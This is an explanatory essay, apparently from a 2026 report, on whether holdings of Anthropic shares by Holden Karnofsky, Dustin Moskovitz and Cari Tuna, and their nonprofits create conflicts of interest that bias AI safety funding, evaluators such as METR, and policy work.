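When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie in 2024, a critic asked whether he would do anything more about the shares, such as selling some of them. The critic thought the conflict might be even more alarming when he was influencing national policy than when he was making grants. Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if governments paused AI development.

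Karnofsky said that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of her shares, though she might do so later. His reasons were that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that giving them up would make little difference because he "could still not claim impartiality" while married to the president of an AI company.

The first reason is partly fair. Karnofsky had no right to sell his wife's property, and it would be odd to expect her to give up a stake in her own company because of his job. But even if she kept the shares, he could avoid roles in which they created a serious conflict, as he partly did when he gave up grantmaking.

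His point about voting rights was stronger in 2024 than it is now. At that time, a founder who sold shares also gave up votes, which could have shifted power to investors who cared less about safety. When Anthropic went public, it created one special share for a company that the founders own. That share gives the founders a majority of the general shareholder vote however many ordinary shares they hold, and it carries no right to profits. Daniela Amodei could probably give away her ordinary shares today without weakening the founders' control, as long as she kept her place in the company that holds the special share.

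Karnofsky was right that divestment would not have made him impartial, because he would still have cared about his wife's career and the success of a company she helped to build. But that doesn't show the money is unimportant. A financial stake can add to the bias of someone who already has a reason to favour a company, and this stake has grown to about $20 billion. If selling the shares wouldn't make him impartial, he also has a reason to stay out of decisions that affect Anthropic.

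In response to the worry about a pause, he said he had stated publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him, and that he tried hard to make sure people he dealt with knew this. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all. He accepted that this would not reassure everyone.

These statements are some evidence that the shares do not control his opinions, since someone protecting an investment would have little reason to call for a worldwide pause. However, he was describing what he would do if he were in charge of the world, and he risked little by saying so because that was not going to happen. His views on more realistic choices are a better test. In 2026, according to Transformer, he favoured safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, which critics saw as motivated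 reasoning by people with a stake in the industry.

The two positions are compatible, since someone could want every company to stop at once and still think that one company slowing down alone would achieve little. But the approach he favours in practice also suits Anthropic's shareholders, and it is impossible to tell from his public statements whether he would have reached the same view without the shares.

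### Giving the shares to a nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna gave Anthropic shares away in 2025, rather than only pledging to do so. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and said it went into a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns. Coacci does not name the nonprofit, date the transfer or make clear whether the couple kept any shares. If they did, they would still have a private interest in the company.

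It is unclear whether the nonprofit is Good Ventures. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which collects the foundation's tax filings, ends in June 2024, too early to show the transfer. Good Ventures had $7.9 billion in assets by then. It had received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million the year after, so giving up $500 million in shares fits the couple's usual practice of moving money out of their personal holdings.

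The stake's percentage of Anthropic depends on when it was valued. Investors valued the company at $60 billion in January 2025 and at $183 billion later that year. A $500 million holding would have been about 0.8% of the company at the first valuation and 0.3% at the second. At the $1.5 trillion listing valuation of November 2026, those percentages would be worth about $12.5 billion and $4.1 billion. The stake is probably worth somewhat less in either case, because Anthropic has issued more shares since.

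After the donation, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer profit personally from these shares. US law bars a charity from handing its assets to the people who run it, and unlike the Anthropic founders, the couple cannot take back what they have given.

However, the financial interest in the share price passes to the nonprofit. As a simple example that leaves out taxes, suppose someone holds $20 billion in shares, about as much as each Anthropic founder holds, and the price falls by 10%.

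| What the owner has done before the fall | Loss to the owner | Loss to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the shares and kept them | $2 billion | None |
| Pledged 80% and keeps the pledge | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Donated all the shares to a nonprofit that still holds them | None | $2 billion |
| Sold all the shares and donated the cash | None | None |

Only selling the shares fully removes the interest in their price, but it also gives up any later gains. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold a $500 million stake in Anthropic in 2025 and donated the cash, charity would have had several billion dollars less by November 2026. So a donor who wants to give as much as possible has a reason to keep the shares, and with them the conflict of interest, even without profiting personally.

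Donors can also keep control over money they no longer own. Good Ventures' 2024 filing lists Moskovitz and Tuna as two of its three directors, both unpaid. If they have a similar role at the nonprofit that received the Anthropic shares, they can still influence when it sells them and which causes get the money. This is normal for a family foundation, but the people deciding on AI safety grants may still be thinking about Anthropic's share price as a result.

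Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, denies that his organisation is tied to Anthropic. Asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he did not think his organisation had the same "personal stakes" as the others involved (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He has a point, because grants advisers do not become rich when Anthropic's shares rise. But Smith also calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the giving that follows the company's listing, so the organisation has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

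The nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's shares may soon be able to sell them. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed to wait up to 180 days after the listing before selling. That period would end in May 2027, or earlier if the company has reported its first-quarter results. If the same terms apply to the nonprofit, its directors will then have to decide whether to keep the shares or sell them.

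## Whether the stakes bias AI safety funding

Critics say that donors with a stake in Anthropic bias AI safety work in the company's favour. This could happen without any donor ordering it. Funders may choose projects that Anthropic likes, grantees may hold back criticism, staff may move between the funders and the company, and grant budgets may rise and fall with its share price.

Some who make this charge have interests of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back campaign groups that accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that favours Anthropic. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, so they gain if the public distrusts safety groups.

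*The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan 2026 report by Bull Moose Project, puts Coefficient Giving at the centre of a network that includes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The New York Post repeated the report's totals of $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog commentary, called the Post's article deceptive. Most of the money has only been pledged, and the $5.9 billion includes Coefficient Giving's grants for causes such as global health.

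A more careful version of the charge comes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good and supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. One commenter on its forum argued that the movement has a conflict of interest simply because it expects large donations from people who own Anthropic shares. The commenter feared that it might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly or slant policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Outsiders who learn about the money could reasonably ask the movement to prove that its advice is unbiased, which is hard in such a technical field.

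### Choosing projects that suit the company

A funder can help a company by favouring the kind of safety work the company likes, even if every project is worthwhile. Critics often give the example of testing AI models, which Anthropic supports and uses in its own safety policy. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy gave in technical AI safety grants in 2024. About 68% of the money, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Unlike the halt that some campaigners want, testing lets companies keep building and selling models.

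A funder with no shares might have made the same grants. Governments need ways to measure dangerous abilities before they can write rules about them, and a bad test result can embarrass the company that built the model. The 2024 figures also cover only technical research, not policy work or campaigns.

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI regulation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

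Politico's reporting is good evidence that the donors had influence in Washington, but much weaker evidence that they used it to help Anthropic. Concern about long-term dangers can lead to very strict rules, including limits on training the most powerful models, which would most restrict companies like Anthropic. To show bias, critics would need examples of fellows favouring rules that suited Anthropic over stricter ones they had reason to think were better.

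### Grantees who hold back

A researcher who depends on Good Ventures may avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing the next grant. The forum commenter pointed out that this can happen even if the funder would have treated the researcher fairly. So even a fair funder has to convince its grantees that they can criticise Anthropic without losing funding.

The fear is understandable because one grant can make a great difference to a small organisation. Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026). It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had to draw on its savings. Part of the drop may be due to accounting, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once. There is no sign that a funder was punishing Redwood, but a group with such uneven income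 has good reason to keep its main donors happy.

Epoch AI is a clearer case of dependence on one funder. Its *Funders* page lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Some of this may have come from Coefficient Giving's other donors rather than from Moskovitz and Tuna, but either way Epoch would struggle to replace a grant as large as the one in October.

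*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, to the organisations that ran and funded them. The evaluators' funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. However, the developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves, and a company has a more direct interest in the results of its own tests than donors have in the results of outside evaluators.

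Critics extend the argument to journalism. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. One group critics name is the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to work in newsrooms. Its director, Cillian Crosson, has said it keeps "strict editorial independence" from donors and that newsrooms control their own stories, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. This makes it hard for a donor to dictate an article, but a donor can still affect coverage by increasing the number of reporters who write about AI risk. Many of those reporters' stories, however, will be unwelcome to AI companies, including Anthropic.

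Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he welcomes criticism. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed actions he thought contradicted the company's safety claims, such as a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply, in which he admits some mistakes and calls Calvin's comments constructive. This may reassure people who worry about offending Anthropic, but grantees mainly need to know how their funders would react.

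### Staff who move between funders and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky is the best-known person to have moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, but Joe Carlsmith did too. Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its grants, including its views on AI risk. He left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

Carlsmith did not soften his views when he joined Anthropic. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being. He acknowledged that employees who choose safety over profit could lose a lot of money, but he valued the security the shares would give him and what they would let him donate.

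One reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares affected his judgement far less than his social circle and his wish to keep a respected job. People are poor judges of their own biases, but if he is right, a grantmaker whose friends work at Anthropic could come to favour the company without owning shares in it.

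The prospect of a job at Anthropic may have a similar effect, because a grantmaker or evaluator who might want to work there one day has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Elizabeth Barnes, founder of the AI testing nonprofit METR, has described the pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing" and said it is hard to compete with them for staff.

Some of the donors' money also helps Anthropic recruit. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile drawn from the foundation's tax filings, lists recent grants of $6.6 million and $2.7 million to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. A critic of Anthropic complained in 2025 that 80,000 Hours was still recommending jobs there. The group may do so simply because it believes that careful people do more good inside AI companies than outside.

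Staff can also leave Anthropic and turn against it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

### A grant budget that depends on the share price

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in assets, including $6 billion in Anthropic shares. If the share price halves, the foundation loses $3 billion, or 30% of its assets. The percentage loss is the percentage fall in the share price multiplied by the fraction of assets in that company, here 50% times 60%.

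US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. The table assumes that the foundation gives exactly the required amount and neither buys nor sells shares.

| Anthropic's share price | Value of the shares | Total assets | Part of assets in Anthropic | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $3 billion | $7 billion | 43% | $350 million |
| Stays the same | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% | $500 million |
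| Doubles | $12 billion | $16 billion | 75% | $800 million |

The foundation becomes more dependent on Anthropic as the company does well. The 21% fall in Anthropic's first days of trading would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion.

Such a foundation has a financial reason to avoid some grants. If it gives $1 million to a campaign that lowers Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, it loses another $6 million on its shares. Few grants could move the share price of such a large company by even that much, so the incentive is negligible for most research projects. The incentive is strongest for campaigns to halt AI training or pass strict laws, since success could destroy much of the company's value.

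Good Ventures' giving has not closely followed its assets. According to filings collected by ProPublica, its assets almost doubled between June 2022 and June 2024, from $4.0 billion to $7.9 billion, while its yearly charitable spending rose by only about 10%, from $344 million to $377 million. In the year to June 2022, spending doubled even though assets fell. A temporary drop in Anthropic's share price might therefore have little effect on grants, although a lasting one would probably reduce them eventually.

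The directors could also decide to accept a smaller budget. If they believe that a halt to AI training would prevent a catastrophe, losing $3 billion should not deter them. The shares are more likely to affect their decisions when they are unsure whether a campaign would do any good.

### Kevin Bass's allegations about METR

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), made the most specific version of the charge. He alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures and that the stock made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He said the stake had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He argued that because Good Ventures funds so much of the field, METR needed Anthropic not to fail. He described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

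His estimate of the stake's value is plausible. It implies that Anthropic's value rose about fifteenfold, from the $60 billion investors gave it in January 2025 to around $920 billion in mid-2026. That is between its valuations of $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion at the November listing.

It is much less certain that Good Ventures owns the shares. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna declined to name the nonprofit that received their stake, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpts. Kindora gives a figure of $10.1 billion, apparently for Good Ventures' total assets. The grants in the same filing suggest it covers the year to June 2025, late enough to include the transfer, but Kindora does not list the foundation's investments.

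Even if Good Ventures does hold the stock, it may not make up most of the portfolio. If the $10.1 billion included Anthropic shares worth $500 million, the other assets were worth $9.6 billion. If the shares later rose to $7.7 billion, the total would be $17.3 billion, about 45% of it in Anthropic. Bass would be right that Anthropic makes up the majority only if the foundation's other assets had shrunk or the filing already included the shares at a much higher value.

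The claim about METR is the weakest part of his argument. METR refuses money from AI companies and now also bars donations from all employees of the leading ones. The funders it names include TED's Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. That list is incomplete, and some of METR's money comes through pooled funds whose donors it does not name. Kindora's list of Good Ventures' largest recent grants does not include METR either. The closest known link is about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of.

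Bass overlooked two other links between METR and Anthropic's early investors. METR has received money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's grant process. It also lists as a funder Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, another investor in Anthropic's first funding round. METR does not say how much either source gave, and it has so many other funders that it could probably survive without them.

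METR also depends on AI companies for free use of their models, which it needs for its research, and a company could withdraw that help after a damaging report. Barnes has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". When she wrote that, METR was still open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now bans such donations.

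### Criticism from groups with ties to the donors

Open criticism of Anthropic counts against the charge of bias, especially when it comes from groups that rely on donors with a stake in the company. METR criticised Anthropic two weeks before the company went public. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

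The second finding is better evidence of independence. Investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products faster, but a company about to sell shares would not want an evaluator to say that it had understated a risk. METR has also given Anthropic some support, though. Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had questioned the methods of the company's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

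The Center for AI Safety was much harsher. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, it organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) names Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, among the signatories. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety grants in 2022 and 2023, so fear of losing Moskovitz's money could have kept it quiet, though the center does not appear among Good Ventures' largest recent grants.

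The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, campaigns for a pause in AI development and pays people to make online videos and other content about AI safety. Its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer, so it does not need Tallinn's money to survive. Its criticism of AI companies is therefore better evidence about Tallinn, who supports a pause against his financial interest, than about groups that depend on his funding.

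In one small but direct example, Transformer published an article about the conflicts that donations from Anthropic staff could create, even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, hopes to advise those donors.

Moskovitz has himself criticised Anthropic, posting on social media that the company and the whole field are moving too fast. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". He had earlier understood from Amodei that the company did not intend to push AI capabilities forward, though some employees later said it had never made an explicit commitment. His statements make it hard to argue that he protects Anthropic from all criticism, but they don't rebut the charge that safety funders are softer on Anthropic than on OpenAI, because he asked every company to slow down.

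### Why the public evidence is hard to interpret

A funder can support some of Anthropic's critics and still be biased against others. Suppose it receives 20 good applications for work that might hurt the company. It would fund ten if it owned no shares in Anthropic, but because it does, it funds only eight. The public sees eight grants to Anthropic's critics and may take them as proof of independence. Outsiders don't see the 12 rejected applications, and even if they did, they couldn't tell which two were rejected because of the shares.

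The effects of money are also hard to separate from those of belief. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it already thought it could reduce AI risk by working closely with a leading AI company. The grant brought it no shares, and Anthropic did not yet exist. The same belief could explain a preference for evaluations, or for placing careful people inside AI companies. But people who have made billions from acting on a belief may be slower to give it up, so the money could matter even though the belief came first.

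A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a field can lose its independence even if everyone in it is sincere. It compared AI safety groups that depend on Anthropic's wealth to a research institute that a drug company pays to evaluate its products. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute will find it harder to report that a drug does not work.

The author predicted that, if the worry is right, within five years wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The author accepted that governments and other foundations could dilute Anthropic's influence by giving more. The prediction about binding limits is a weak test of bias, since those groups would also grow slowly if donors with no stake in Anthropic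 found their proposals unconvincing.
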